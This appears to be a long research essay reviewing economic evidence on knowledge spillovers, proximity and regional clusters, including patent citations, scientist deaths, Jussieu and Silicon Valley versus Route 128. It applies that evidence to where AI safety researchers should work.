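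Citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited more often than the controls did. The effect was strongest for metropolitan areas, where citing patents were roughly two to six times as likely as the controls to match, depending on the group of patents. The effect faded with time, as one would expect if news of an invention eventually spreads.

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, objected that the technology classes used to choose the controls were too broad. Suppose one class covers X-ray machines for both hospitals and airports, and makers of hospital machines cluster in Cleveland. A patent on a hospital machine will mostly be cited by other hospital-machine patents, many of them from Cleveland, while the controls will include airport machines from elsewhere. Citations will then look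 local even if nobody in Cleveland has learned anything from a neighbour. When Thompson and Fox-Kean drew their controls from much narrower subclasses, they no longer found a local effect within the United States, only a tendency to cite patents from one's own country.

Narrow subclasses also have a drawback, because many citing patents have no close counterpart and drop out of the comparison. But the objection is sound and applies to any study that infers spillovers from similar people being in the same place.

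Later studies measured distance directly instead of asking whether two patents came from the same state or city. State borders are a poor guide to who meets whom. Philadelphia and Camden, for example, are in different states but face each other across a river. A 2014 article by Murata, Nakajima and two colleagues measured distance directly and found that citations were local even with the narrowest controls. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* uses clusters of research laboratories identified at scales such as 5, 10 and 20 miles, and finds that the effect is strongest at short distances and weakens quickly as distance grows.

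The internet does not seem to have removed the effect. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* applies the 1993 method to patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006. It follows each group for ten years and uses several ways of choosing similar controls. The tendency to cite nearby patents has grown since the 1980s.

Patent examiners add many of the citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that hers cites. Thompson (2006) used examiners' citations as a comparison, because examiners look for relevant patents wherever they come from. He found that American inventors' own citations were about 25% more likely than examiners' to be to patents from the inventor's state or metropolitan area. This comparison avoids most of the problems with technology classes.

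Still, anyone can read a patent, so these studies are better evidence that people notice what their neighbours are doing than that they pick up tacit knowledge from them. Moretti also found that inventors who moved to larger clusters cited more patents, especially local ones, but a large cluster has more local patents to cite. Noticing other people's work is useful in a field where nobody can read everything, but it is a smaller benefit than learning a craft, and a good newsletter could provide some of it.

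### When star scientists die

When a scientist dies unexpectedly, collaborators lose the chance to learn from them for reasons unrelated to the collaborators' own work. Azoulay and colleagues (2010) used such deaths to estimate how much scientists gain from an eminent collaborator. According to the working paper version of the article, they started with 10,349 elite life scientists and identified those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, which left 112.

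These 112 stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched almost all of these coauthors with similar scientists who had worked with a surviving star. They counted each person's papers, giving more weight to those in more influential journals, and compared the two groups before and after the death.

After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to a comparison group and did not recover. Part of the drop was inevitable because the coauthors could no longer write new papers with the star. But their output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%, which is better evidence of a spillover. The losses were no larger when the star had links to the committees that award federal research grants, which suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than help with getting funding.

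Coauthors at the star's own institution did not lose more than coauthors elsewhere, as they should have if those ideas had spread mainly through daily contact. The estimates imply a fall of about 5% for coauthors at the same institution and 9% for those elsewhere. The difference is well within the margin of error, which allows for an extra local loss of about four percentage points at most. Azoulay told MIT News in 2008 that the lack of a larger local loss was the big surprise of the study.

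Closeness of topic seemed to matter more than distance. Azoulay and colleagues measured it by how much the subject keywords of the star's and the coauthor's papers overlapped, excluding their joint papers. The quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, and the rest lost about 6%. (The paper gives 12.2% for the closest quarter, which appears to be the extra loss, not the total.) This difference is only just statistically significant, and when the researchers estimated a separate effect for each quarter, they could not rule out that all four were the same. The evidence that topic matters is therefore weaker than it first appears, though still better than the evidence for distance.

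The paper cautions against reading too much into its result on distance. When a star dies, nearby colleagues lose an ally in disputes over laboratory space as well as a source of ideas, and their institution may do something to make up for the death. Losing an ally would make the local decline larger, so it cannot explain why the decline was not larger, but help from the institution could explain it, for example if the institution quickly hired a replacement.

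A more important limitation is that everyone in the study had already written a paper with the star. Coauthors can telephone the star, and they know what to ask about. The study did not include people who had only casual contact with the star, such as a biologist two floors down who never worked with her but sometimes had lunch with her. The idea of knowledge in the air is supposed to apply to these people.

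### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) did look at everyone in the department. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, Germany's universities lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians. The scientists they lost included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann.

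The losses were very uneven. Göttingen dismissed eleven mathematicians, while some departments dismissed nobody. The universities were also slow to fill the gaps. In late 1934, the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were vacant, when two or three would have been normal. Waldinger could therefore use publications from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists who had lost many colleagues with those who had lost none.

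Waldinger found no sign that scientists who lost colleagues published less, even if the colleagues had been outstanding. His 2009 version of *Peer Effects in Science* repeats the test within specialisms, for example by counting only the other theoretical physicists in a department as a theoretical physicist's colleagues, and again finds no sign of an effect.

Waldinger found no effect of losing colleagues on the output of those who stayed, but something else might have made up for the loss. Those who stayed might have worked harder in the hope of getting a vacant chair, or taken over the laboratories of the people who had gone. However, scientists in the affected departments were no more likely to win promotion, and the results were similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who rarely need a laboratory. Research grants did not shift towards the affected departments either, although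 Waldinger had grant records for only two years, and these show who received money but not how much. Other side effects, such as extra teaching for the remaining staff, should have reduced their output and made colleagues look more valuable than they were, so they would not explain why he found no effect.

His 2009 version also reports that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and that the loss came entirely from recent collaborations. Many of these coauthors were at other universities. German scientists of the time wrote to one another constantly and often met at conferences, so they could collaborate over long distances without the internet.

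Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty is very important for doctoral students but makes no difference to professors. The paper's explanation is that young researchers do not yet belong to a network outside their university. In a study of mathematics students, Waldinger (2010) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised the chance of publishing a dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points.

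Bosquet and Combes, in *Do Large Departments Make Academics More Productive?*, suggest that departments do make a difference to established academics. They follow individuals over time and find that a department's characteristics can explain as much of a person's output as the person's own characteristics. The most helpful departments have members who publish at similar rates in a variety of fields, while size matters less. But academics and departments choose each other, and Bosquet and Combes have to account for this with statistical controls, whereas Waldinger uses an outside event. I would trust Waldinger more on German professors in the 1930s, but I wouldn't rely heavily on either study for a research field in which most people are new.

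McAleese's counts imply that nearly two thirds of the people in AI safety in 2025 had joined since 2022. Many of them must be more like the students Waldinger studied than the professors.

### Who meets whom in a building

Professors and established coauthors already know whom to ask. Being in the same place may do more for people who have not yet met. The best evidence for this comes from a Paris university where asbestos removal forced labs to relocate.

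Asbestos removal forced the Jussieu campus in Paris to move laboratories wherever there was space, so some ended up beside neighbours they would not have chosen. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found that moving two laboratories together made them 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. When the moves separated laboratories, their existing collaborations did not suffer.

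That last result fits well with the findings on deaths and dismissals. Distance seems to prevent new collaborations much more than it disrupts existing ones. If so, studies will find that distance matters a great deal for strangers and hardly at all for people who already collaborate, and these findings will not contradict each other.

Jussieu is only one campus, and most pairs of laboratories on any campus never work together, so 3.5 times the usual rate may still be low. More joint papers also don't necessarily mean better ones. It is easy to start a project with someone next door, whether or not it is worth doing, and Catalini found that neighbours were more likely to pursue both weak projects and very good ones.

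Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2024), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest American co-working buildings for technology companies. The start-ups did not choose their offices. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it, but the effect disappeared within about 20 metres. Beyond that distance, start-ups on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors.

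The effect depended on people socializing, and it was largest between start-ups that went to the same events but were otherwise unalike, perhaps because similar companies already know the same things. The study's main weakness is that it measures the adoption of web technologies, which are public products with written instructions. Adopting one is much easier than learning how to do research. As with patent citations, the neighbour may have contributed little more than a recommendation.

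People in the same institution can fail to meet even when they would benefit. Boudreau and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence, although the researchers were already looking for grants and the study measured applications, not discoveries. Brief meetings may therefore give people some of the benefit of living near each other.

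### Chance meetings across Silicon Valley

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data to identify meetings between employees of different companies in Silicon Valley. They then asked whether companies whose employees met more often later cited each other's patents more.

Two companies might arrange meetings because they already work on the same problem, in which case they would cite each other anyway. Atkin and his colleagues therefore used meetings between the companies' neighbours to predict meetings between the companies themselves. For example, a law firm might be next door to one chip company and a dental clinic next door to another. If the lawyers and dentists often cross paths, it is probably because people from both places use the same cafés and roads, so employees of the chip companies will cross paths too. The researchers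 still found that meetings predicted in this way led to substantially more citations.

The method assumes that neighbouring companies resemble each other only in where their people go. That assumption could fail if a developer put related tenants in both places. Phone records can show that two people were near each other, but not whether they talked. Here too, a citation is only a modest sign of learning. But this is the only one of these studies that looks directly at chance meetings across a whole region, and it found an effect.

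### Remote teams

Remote work would weaken the case for clusters if it were as good as working in person. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They compared how disruptive the work of teams in one city was with that of teams spread over several. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it was based on, which suggests that it replaced that work.

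Remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work, regardless of field, period or team size. Members in different cities tended to collaborate on late technical tasks, such as running the analysis, and less often on forming the idea and designing the study. One would roughly expect this if early thinking depends on tacit knowledge and later tasks can follow written instructions.

However, these teams were not randomly assigned to be remote. People may work with someone in another city mainly when they need a particular dataset or instrument, and such projects may be less original wherever their members live. Most of the half-century studied also came before good video calls. The study's large size does not remove these problems.

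*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) makes a smaller and cleaner comparison, among software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments on their code than those who did not, even though the comments were made online. Most of this difference disappeared when the pandemic closed both buildings, which is good evidence that sitting together had caused it.

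Engineers who sat near their teammates also wrote less code, especially the senior ones, who were busy helping the others. A company that measured only short-term output would therefore favor remote work, but sitting near colleagues raised engineers' pay in the long run. The study covers one company, and the work was not research, but the pattern is the same as in Germany, where juniors gain most from having experienced people around.

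### An office or a region

If the gains from proximity come from sharing a building, any well-filled office can provide them. A funder could then rent a floor in a cheap city, fill it with sixty AI safety researchers and expect them to learn from one another about as well as they would in Berkeley. But those researchers would miss out if the gains come from a whole region, because only a large hub could provide them.

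The studies with the most convincing designs look at short distances: the asbestos at Jussieu, the co-working offices, the Harvard sessions and the engineers a few blocks apart. They suggest that the benefits fade quickly with distance. If 20 metres is enough to stop one start-up from copying another, a researcher in Berkeley gains very little just from Anthropic being across the bay in San Francisco. To gain more, she has to go to the same seminars, parties or shared offices as the people who work there.

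The evidence that being in the same region helps is weaker but not negligible. Citations are local over distances of miles, which is too far for a shared corridor to explain, and the phone data also support a regional effect. So does Murata and Nakajima's 4% gain, which covers inventors anywhere in a commuting zone who had no link to the newcomers through an employer or a patent. But some of those inventors may have worked in the same building as the newcomers or next door, and data on commuting zones cannot separate them from inventors thirty miles away.

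A region also determines who is available to share an office. One office of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, about twice as many as two separate offices of 50, which contain 1,225 each. This difference overstates the benefit of putting everyone together, because most of the extra pairs would sit too far apart to talk much. The Harvard result also suggests that an organizer could introduce people from the two smaller offices in an afternoon.

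I think a good office gives a new researcher most of the benefits of daily contact, and a large region adds a wider choice of people to meet. It is still unclear how much that wider choice is worth. The most useful study would compare people in similar shared offices in large and small hubs, ideally assigned at random. A programme with more qualified applicants than places could run such a study fairly cheaply.

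### One safety result, at home and abroad

Suppose a team in Berkeley publishes a method for detecting when a language model gives an answer that it internally represents as false. The team trains a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes while answering. They report that the probe is right 95% of the time and publish their code and data.

A researcher in Warsaw can read the paper on the day it appears. She gets the idea, the mathematics, the main result and a working program, which is most of what the team produced. When she tries the probe on a different model, it is right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. She does not know whether she made a mistake, the new model works differently, or the original result was fragile.

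Someone who eats lunch with the team knows more than the paper reports. They know that an early version of the probe had only learned to spot the word "not", because most of the false statements in the data contained it. The team fixed this by rewriting the data, and the paper covers the whole episode in half a sentence about balancing the examples. The colleague also knows that the team left out poor results from two other models because it never found out why they occurred. None of this knowledge is tacit, so the team could have put it in an appendix and saved the researcher in Warsaw a month.

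Other things would be hard to put in an appendix. The most experienced member of the team can tell from a training curve that the probe has found a shortcut, because the curve rises too quickly. She could write "be suspicious if it rises too quickly", but a beginner would not know how quickly is too quickly. Unlike the colleague at lunch, the junior researcher who sits beside her for several months learns this by seeing which curves worry her.

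The colleague may also hear that the team has lost faith in probes and started on something else. This could be the most valuable thing anyone learns from the project, because it might save another group a year of work and will not be published until the team's next paper. If the team worked at a frontier lab, however, confidentiality rules might prevent its members from sharing their plans with a friend outside the lab.

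The researcher in Warsaw can get some of this by email. If she asks whether the data had a problem with negation, the team will probably tell her. But she has to suspect the problem before she can ask about it, and a stranger's vague message that "it doesn't work on my model" is easy to ignore. If she had spent a month in the team's office the year before, she could send the same message and expect a proper answer. Judging by Jussieu, the relationship would probably not weaken much after she went home.

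If she worked in the Bay Area but in a different office from the team's, she might or might not hear about the word "not" at a seminar or a party. Someone at a shared office in London might likewise hear about London results early, but would usually hear about the Berkeley result only once the paper was out. The larger hub's advantage is that more results start there, but to benefit she needs to know some of the people who produce them, and working in the Bay Area does not guarantee that.

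## Why Silicon Valley outgrew Route 128

In the 1970s the United States had two leading clusters of electronics companies: Silicon Valley, at the southern end of the Bay Area, and Route 128, a ring road around Boston. Both had grown up beside great universities with the help of military money, and both had the skilled workers, specialized suppliers and knowledgeable neighbours that Marshall described. If having people in one trade close together were enough, the two clusters should have done about equally well, so comparing their histories is a rough test of that idea.

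### How far the regions diverged

The best-known account is the 1994 book *Regional Advantage* by AnnaLee Saxenian of the University of California, Berkeley. The figures here come from *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996), her shorter article on the same comparison. In 1975 Silicon Valley and Route 128 had roughly the same number of technology jobs. By 1990 Silicon Valley had added some 150,000, three times as many as Route 128. In 1990 Silicon Valley exported more than $11 billion of electronics, compared with $4.6 billion for Route 128, and it had 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies, while Route 128 had 4.

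Silicon Valley's leading chip makers went through a crisis in the 1980s, but the region recovered quickly, partly through a wave of start-ups. Route 128 began to decline early in the same decade, and its start-ups did not make up for the layoffs at its older companies.

Starting the comparison in 1975 leaves out an earlier change. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, uses Saxenian's data to show that Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley in 1965, but that Silicon Valley was about 15% ahead by 1975. Silicon Valley gained more ground relative to Route 128 in that decade than in the next fifteen years. A good explanation therefore has to cover the 1960s as well as the 1980s, when most of Saxenian's examples are set.

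### Two ways to organize a region

Saxenian thinks the regions differed in how their companies dealt with one another. In Silicon Valley's "network-based system", as she calls it, companies specialized, bought parts from one another and formed alliances, and engineers changed jobs often and kept in touch with former colleagues. In Route 128's system of independent firms, a few large companies made most of what they needed themselves, kept their work secret and expected loyalty from their staff. According to Starr's *Review of Annalee Saxenian, Regional Advantage* (1995), people in Massachusetts frowned on leaving one company for another, and even more on leaving to join a start-up.

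Self-sufficiency helps a large company when technology changes slowly, because it can make its own parts cheaply and control its market. When technology changes fast, the company may be left with equipment and skills it no longer needs. Neighbouring companies suffer too, because the engineers and suppliers a new company would want are already inside the big ones.

Saxenian compares two young companies, Apollo and Sun, that made workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo, on Route 128, pioneered the workstation in 1980. Sun started in Silicon Valley two years later, and by most accounts its product was worse. Apollo designed its own processor and used an operating system that made its machines incompatible with everyone else's. Sun used UNIX, an existing operating system, published its specifications, and bought almost all its components from other companies.

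Buying components let Sun release four generations of major new products in its first five years. By the time a competitor had copied a Sun workstation, Sun was selling the next one. Sun's machines also cost half as much as Apollo's. Sun took the lead in 1987, and Apollo had fallen to fourth place in the industry by the time Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought it in 1989.

Some of this was Apollo's own fault. In 1985 a Silicon Valley company, MIPS, offered it an advanced processor of a new type called RISC. Apollo refused, then spent 30% of its research budget developing a RISC chip that was no faster than the one it could have bought two years earlier. Apollo could get the part it needed from 3,000 miles away, so a shortage of local suppliers does not explain the mistake. Saxenian would reply that Apollo's managers had learned their habits on Route 128. The whole management team had come from Prime,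 an older computer company there.

Her other pair is HP, in Silicon Valley, and the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), on Route 128. In 1990 each had revenues of about $13 billion, but HP made a profit of $771 million and DEC lost $95 million. At the start of the 1980s both made nearly everything in-house. HP then began buying more from outside and made its internal suppliers compete with other companies for its orders. It also worked with smaller neighbours. Weitek, for example, designed very fast chips but had no factory, so HP manufactured them. HP's engineers suggested adapting the designs to HP's more advanced process, and the resulting chip was better than either company could have made alone.

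DEC kept making its own parts and was slow to accept that customers wanted UNIX machines and personal computers. It also accounted for almost 20% of high-technology jobs around Route 128, while HP had 8% of those in Silicon Valley. An engineer who left DEC had fewer places to go, and DEC treated people who left as outcasts.

DEC had its headquarters in Massachusetts and a laboratory in Palo Alto, so the two regions can be compared within one company. Tom Furlong, who had run workstation groups in both places, told Saxenian that bringing out a new workstation took twice as long and many more people in the East. In Palo Alto he could buy what he needed from small companies nearby. The laboratory had developed advanced RISC and UNIX technology in the early 1980s, but headquarters ignored it. People at DEC claimed that Sun and MIPS got more out of the laboratory's work than DEC did.

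This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the region. A small office far from headquarters may move faster wherever it is, and another member of the Palo Alto group said the group cherished the distance. Furlong also left for a Silicon Valley company, so he was hardly neutral. Saxenian chose her companies after she knew which had succeeded, so her cases can't show how often a network helped a company, though they show clearly how one could.

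### Costs, congestion and defence spending

Economists often explain the decline of a cluster by congestion costs, such as rents and salaries that rise as the cluster grows. Saxenian argues that these costs cannot explain Route 128's decline. Silicon Valley was more densely populated, so congestion should have slowed its growth first. It also had higher wages and much more expensive land and offices during the 1980s, while taxes were about the same in California and Massachusetts.

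Her argument is a reason to doubt that congestion caused the divergence, though congestion may still have done harm. Silicon Valley might have grown even faster with cheaper housing, and companies in both regions had been moving routine manufacturing to cheaper places since the 1960s.

Density could also have helped Silicon Valley. If people learn most from those within walking distance, as the studies of buildings and campuses suggest, a denser region should produce more contact between companies. But Saxenian's interviews suggest that density wasn't the whole explanation. Her engineers complained of secrecy and in-house supply in Massachusetts, and moving the companies closer together would have fixed neither.

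Route 128 depended more on military orders than Silicon Valley did, and cuts in defence spending made its problems worse. But its electronics industry began to shrink in 1984, when the value of its main military contracts was still rising.

The network explanation fits the 1960s less well. Adams (2011), in *Growing where you are planted*, found from business directories that two thirds of Silicon Valley's high-technology workers in 1970 were in branches of companies based elsewhere, such as IBM. The workforce in his data grew from 39,647 in 1961 to 97,820 in 1970, and these branches accounted for about 70% of the increase. Distant executives made the branches' important decisions, which looks more like Saxenian's description of Route 128 than of Silicon Valley.

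The pattern reversed in the 1970s, when employment at local companies doubled, from 31,884 to 65,129, while the branches shrank. Adams argues that the branches made this possible by bringing in enough engineers for people to build a career by moving between companies. The directories cover only manufacturing plants with at least 20 employees, so they miss the smallest start-ups. Even so, Silicon Valley seems to have become large before it had much of the organization that Saxenian credits for its later growth.

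### The case for semiconductors

*Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence* (Kenney and von Burg, 1999) attributes Silicon Valley's lead to its main product and gives its culture little weight. Silicon Valley specialized in semiconductors, the material of computer chips, while Route 128 specialized in minicomputers, mid-sized machines that several people shared. Chips go into a wide range of products, so each improvement gave start-ups something new to make. Minicomputers led to far fewer new products, and personal computers and workstations eventually replaced them.

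The explanation is simple and fits the large role of chips in Silicon Valley's growth. According to Saxenian's data, which Gilson reproduces, the number of jobs in semiconductors and other electronic components rose from 28,500 in 1970 to 64,000 in 1980 in Silicon Valley, while it stayed at about 19,000 along Route 128.

But in 1959 Route 128 had 27,500 component jobs and Silicon Valley only 10,000. Many of these jobs would have been in vacuum tubes, the technology that semiconductors replaced, so the figures overstate Route 128's lead in chips. Still, Route 128 led in components at the start and did not end up with the chip industry, which Kenney and von Burg need to explain.

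In *Comment on Kenney and von Burg*, Saxenian (1999) replied that Kenney and von Burg had described what happened without giving a mechanism. Route 128 also had advanced chip skills, at independent makers such as Analog Devices and at DEC, which later developed the highly regarded Alpha processor. Saxenian asked why nobody in the region made wider use of those skills. She also argued that if an early lead in chips gave a region everything that followed from them, Silicon Valley should have led in minicomputers too, since they contain chips.

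Saxenian's best evidence comes from computer networking equipment, an industry that grew up after the research for her book. Route 128 had many companies in the business, some with superior market positions and excellent technology, but by the mid-1990s Silicon Valley's Cisco, 3Com and Ascend dominated it. Saxenian blames the secrecy and self-sufficiency of Route 128 companies like Cabletron. But she also mentions Chipcom, which built a more open organization and still missed a major change in technology. Chipcom's failure suggests that an open company cannot do well by itself in a closed region, or that openness matters less than she thinks. Networking equipment also needs chips, so Kenney and von Burg could cite the industry as evidence for their own explanation. It is harder for them to do the same with software, another of her examples.

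Kenney later took a position between the two. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* argues that a region's culture is as much a result of its business activity as a cause of it, and that people in Silicon Valley learned theirs. This seems plausible, since engineers who see colleagues leave for start-ups and get rich will soon stop thinking of leaving as disloyal. If so, someone who observed the region in the late 1980s, as Saxenian did, could easily mistake an effect of growth for its cause.

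### The case for California's employment law

Gilson accepted Saxenian's view that engineers carried knowledge between companies, but thought she had missed why they moved so often. Many employers make staff sign non-compete agreements, which are promises not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Massachusetts enforced these agreements and California did not. California's rule dates from the 1870s, when the new state was trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal system, so it was not designed to help high-technology companies.

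Each company would like to hire its competitors' engineers while preventing its own from leaving. If every company uses non-competes, engineers stay put and companies learn little from each other. They might all be better off if none could use non-competes, but a company that gave them up alone would lose engineers without being able to hire its competitors'. California's law solves this problem by making non-competes unenforceable for every company.

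Turnover in Silicon Valley was high, averaging more than 35% a year at electronics companies in the 1970s, according to Gilson. Companies in both regions tried to stop people from leaving. Saxenian's book, quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, describes how Data General, a Route 128 company, repeatedly sued former employees, while Silicon Valley companies tried a few lawsuits without success and came to accept high turnover. She treats the difference as cultural, but Gilson thinks Silicon Valley companies gave up suing because the law was against them.

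Two regions are too few to tell who is right, but if the law matters, people should also change jobs often in the rest of California. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, using a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still have the same employer as the month before. They studied men with college degrees in metropolitan areas with computer clusters. According to the working paper, the data run from 1994 to 2001 and cover 44,202 men in all industries, of whom about 2.4% changed employers in a given month, or roughly a one in four chance over a year.

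Men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than men in computer clusters outside California, and rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters. This favours Gilson's explanation, because a culture peculiar to Silicon Valley would not explain the high rates in Los Angeles or San Diego.

Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The law covers every industry, so it can't have raised mobility by itself. To explain the difference, Fallick and colleagues propose a model in which g companies each design the same computer part, and the quality of each design is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and γ. The best design has an expected quality of γg/(g + 1), which is two thirds of γ with two companies and nine tenths with nine. Once the best design is known, engineers from the losing companies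 can move to the winner and help it expand. Frequent job changes are therefore useful when results are very uncertain, meaning γ is large, and mostly a nuisance otherwise.

The model also allows for the weaker incentive to train staff that Duranton and Puga described, since part of the benefit goes to the worker's next employer. Let β be the share of the value of their work that engineers receive in a new job. Adding another company raises output per worker only if

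β > (g − 1)/(3g − 1).

The right-hand side rises with g but never reaches one third, so another competitor is always worth having if engineers keep at least a third of that value. The trade-off between reallocating people and training them is real, but the exact threshold depends on convenient assumptions about how quality varies and what training costs.

Results in AI safety seem uncertain enough for this kind of movement to be useful, since most lines of research will probably come to little. But while computer makers could test the parts they bought, researchers often disagree about which safety methods work. People might leave a failing project for a better one, or a good project for one that is merely better funded.

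### What happened in Michigan

Fallick and colleagues compare different places, which may differ in more than their laws. Michigan changed its law, so researchers can compare the same place before and after. According to FindLaw's *Non-Compete Agreements Take a Toll on Specialized Technical Workers, MIT Researcher Finds*, the state had banned non-competes for nearly 75 years when its legislature accidentally repealed the ban in 1985 while rewriting its antitrust law. Because the repeal was accidental, Michigan is a natural experiment, like Rochester after Kodak.

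Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, compared the change in how often inventors switched employers after the repeal with the change in other states over the same years. They also accounted for changes in the car industry, whose troubles could have affected mobility because it is so important in Michigan. They found that enforcing non-competes reduces movement between employers. Together with the Californian evidence, this fairly strongly supports the first half of Gilson's argument.

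Neither study shows that the extra movement made a region grow. Michigan had roughly the same rule as California for most of the twentieth century and did not produce a Silicon Valley. California's other computer clusters, where engineers changed jobs about as often, did not catch up with the one around San Jose. A ban on non-competes may help a cluster that already has many competing employers, but it can't create one. Gilson warned other states against simply copying California's law. He thought they should consider whether their industries would gain enough from spillovers to offset the weaker incentive to innovate when staff can leave with what they know.

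### What two regions can show

Route 128 alone is enough to refute the claim that any large cluster of skilled people will keep prospering.

Comparing the two regions can't settle why Silicon Valley did better. They had different companies, products and laws, and with only two regions, each of these differences fits the outcome equally well. Several explanations could also be true at once. California's law could have made it easy to leave a company, chips could have given people a reason to start new ones, and the habits that Saxenian saw could have developed as more people did so. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare many regions or study a change within one. So far they have such evidence for the effect of law on job changes, but not for the effect of job changes on growth.

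Boston's later history is a reason to be careful with any of these explanations. Greater Boston never regained its position in computers, but it became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, much of it in Cambridge, a few minutes' walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Massachusetts kept enforcing non-competes during this growth, and didn't limit most of them to a year until 2018. Biotechnology companies can protect a drug with a patent, so they may have less to gain from their neighbours' secrets than computer companies had. Boston also remains strong in AI research, and *Location Discussion Takeaways* named it as the best American alternative if the rationalist community had to leave California.

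Boston's recovery fits Saxenian's view better than the view that a region's first technology decides its future. In her 1999 reply, she objected that Kenney and von Burg offered little hope to places like Boston, and she argued that companies could change how they worked. But the recovery came largely from a different industry with different companies, so it doesn't show that the old companies could have reformed.

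### What kind of hub the Bay Area is

An AI safety hub could resemble either of Saxenian's regions. These are the features that would make the difference, adapted from hers.

| Feature | Hub built on networks | Hub of self-sufficient organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Job changes | Common, and people stay in touch with former colleagues | Rare, and colleagues see leaving as disloyal |
| Offices | Several organizations share a building | Each organization has its own, closed to outsiders |
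| Publication | Methods, data and failures come out early | Only finished successes come out, if anything does |
| Confidentiality | Covers specific secrets | Covers most of the work and continues after people leave |

Job changes are the easiest of these to observe, yet nobody seems to have published a turnover rate for AI safety organizations. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, *Location Discussion Takeaways* mentions two people who had each worked for four organizations by late 2020, though not the same four, and not all of the organizations worked on AI safety.

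The post also shows that some of these organizations were closely linked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization in Berkeley, shared a senior staff member with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that did much of the administration for LessWrong. When MIRI considered moving to rural New Hampshire, the author worried that people there would have nothing except MIRI, so joining would take a great deal of commitment and leaving would be frightening. Adam Scholl, another member of the community, noted that people in the Bay Area can change jobs without having to find a new home and new friends. DEC's engineers were closer to the situation the author feared in New Hampshire.

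As in Silicon Valley, new AI safety organizations often come out of old ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. That same year, Paul Christiano left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, whose evaluation team later became METR. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. All these moves were within the Bay Area. But they involve prominent people whose moves make the news, so they are weak evidence about junior researchers. A better measure would be the share of all safety staff who change employers each year, calculated separately for the Bay Area and London. The field has about a thousand people, so anyone could work this out from public career profiles.

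A Californian lab can't use a non-compete to stop a safety researcher from joining a competitor or an outside evaluator. British courts will enforce non-competes if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff in Britain out of competing jobs for up to a year. If AI researchers respond to non-competes as Michigan's inventors did, they will change jobs less often in London than in the Bay Area.

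Under California's rule, employers can still demand confidentiality. In 1999 Gilson worried that courts might bar people from new jobs because they would inevitably disclose their old employer's secrets, which would in effect bring back non-competes. In AI safety, the best-documented problem has been restrictions on criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Such a promise could stop a safety researcher from telling her new colleagues what had gone wrong at her last job, which is the kind of knowledge that job changes are supposed to spread.

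Shared offices such as Constellation and Mox already bring several organizations together. Frontier labs work in their own buildings and have good reasons to restrict visitors, since someone who stole a model could do serious harm with it. Saxenian noted that the East Coast research laboratories were larger and better funded than the Californian ones, but routinely forbade researchers to discuss their work. A frontier lab's safety team may face similar limits on discussing its work, even if it is a short train ride from Berkeley.

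The evidence on publication is mixed. Nonprofits in Berkeley publish much of their work quickly, and frontier labs publish safety research too. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, which looks a little like HP's work with Weitek. But they could test the models over the internet, so they didn't need to be in the same city. Outsiders can't tell how much safety research the labs leave unpublished.

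The nonprofits and shared offices look like Saxenian's Silicon Valley. The labs are a mixture of Silicon Valley and Route 128, because they can't stop employees from leaving but can limit what those employees say afterwards.

London may be closer to Route 128 than the Bay Area is, in that more of its staff work for a single organization. The UK AI Security Institute employs about half of the London staff of the ten largest technical organizations, while Anthropic employs about a quarter of their Bay Area staff. Counting smaller organizations would lower both shares. DEC was a problem for Route 128 mainly because it was so closed, and a government institute that published freely and lent its staff to other organizations could be just as large without doing the same harm.

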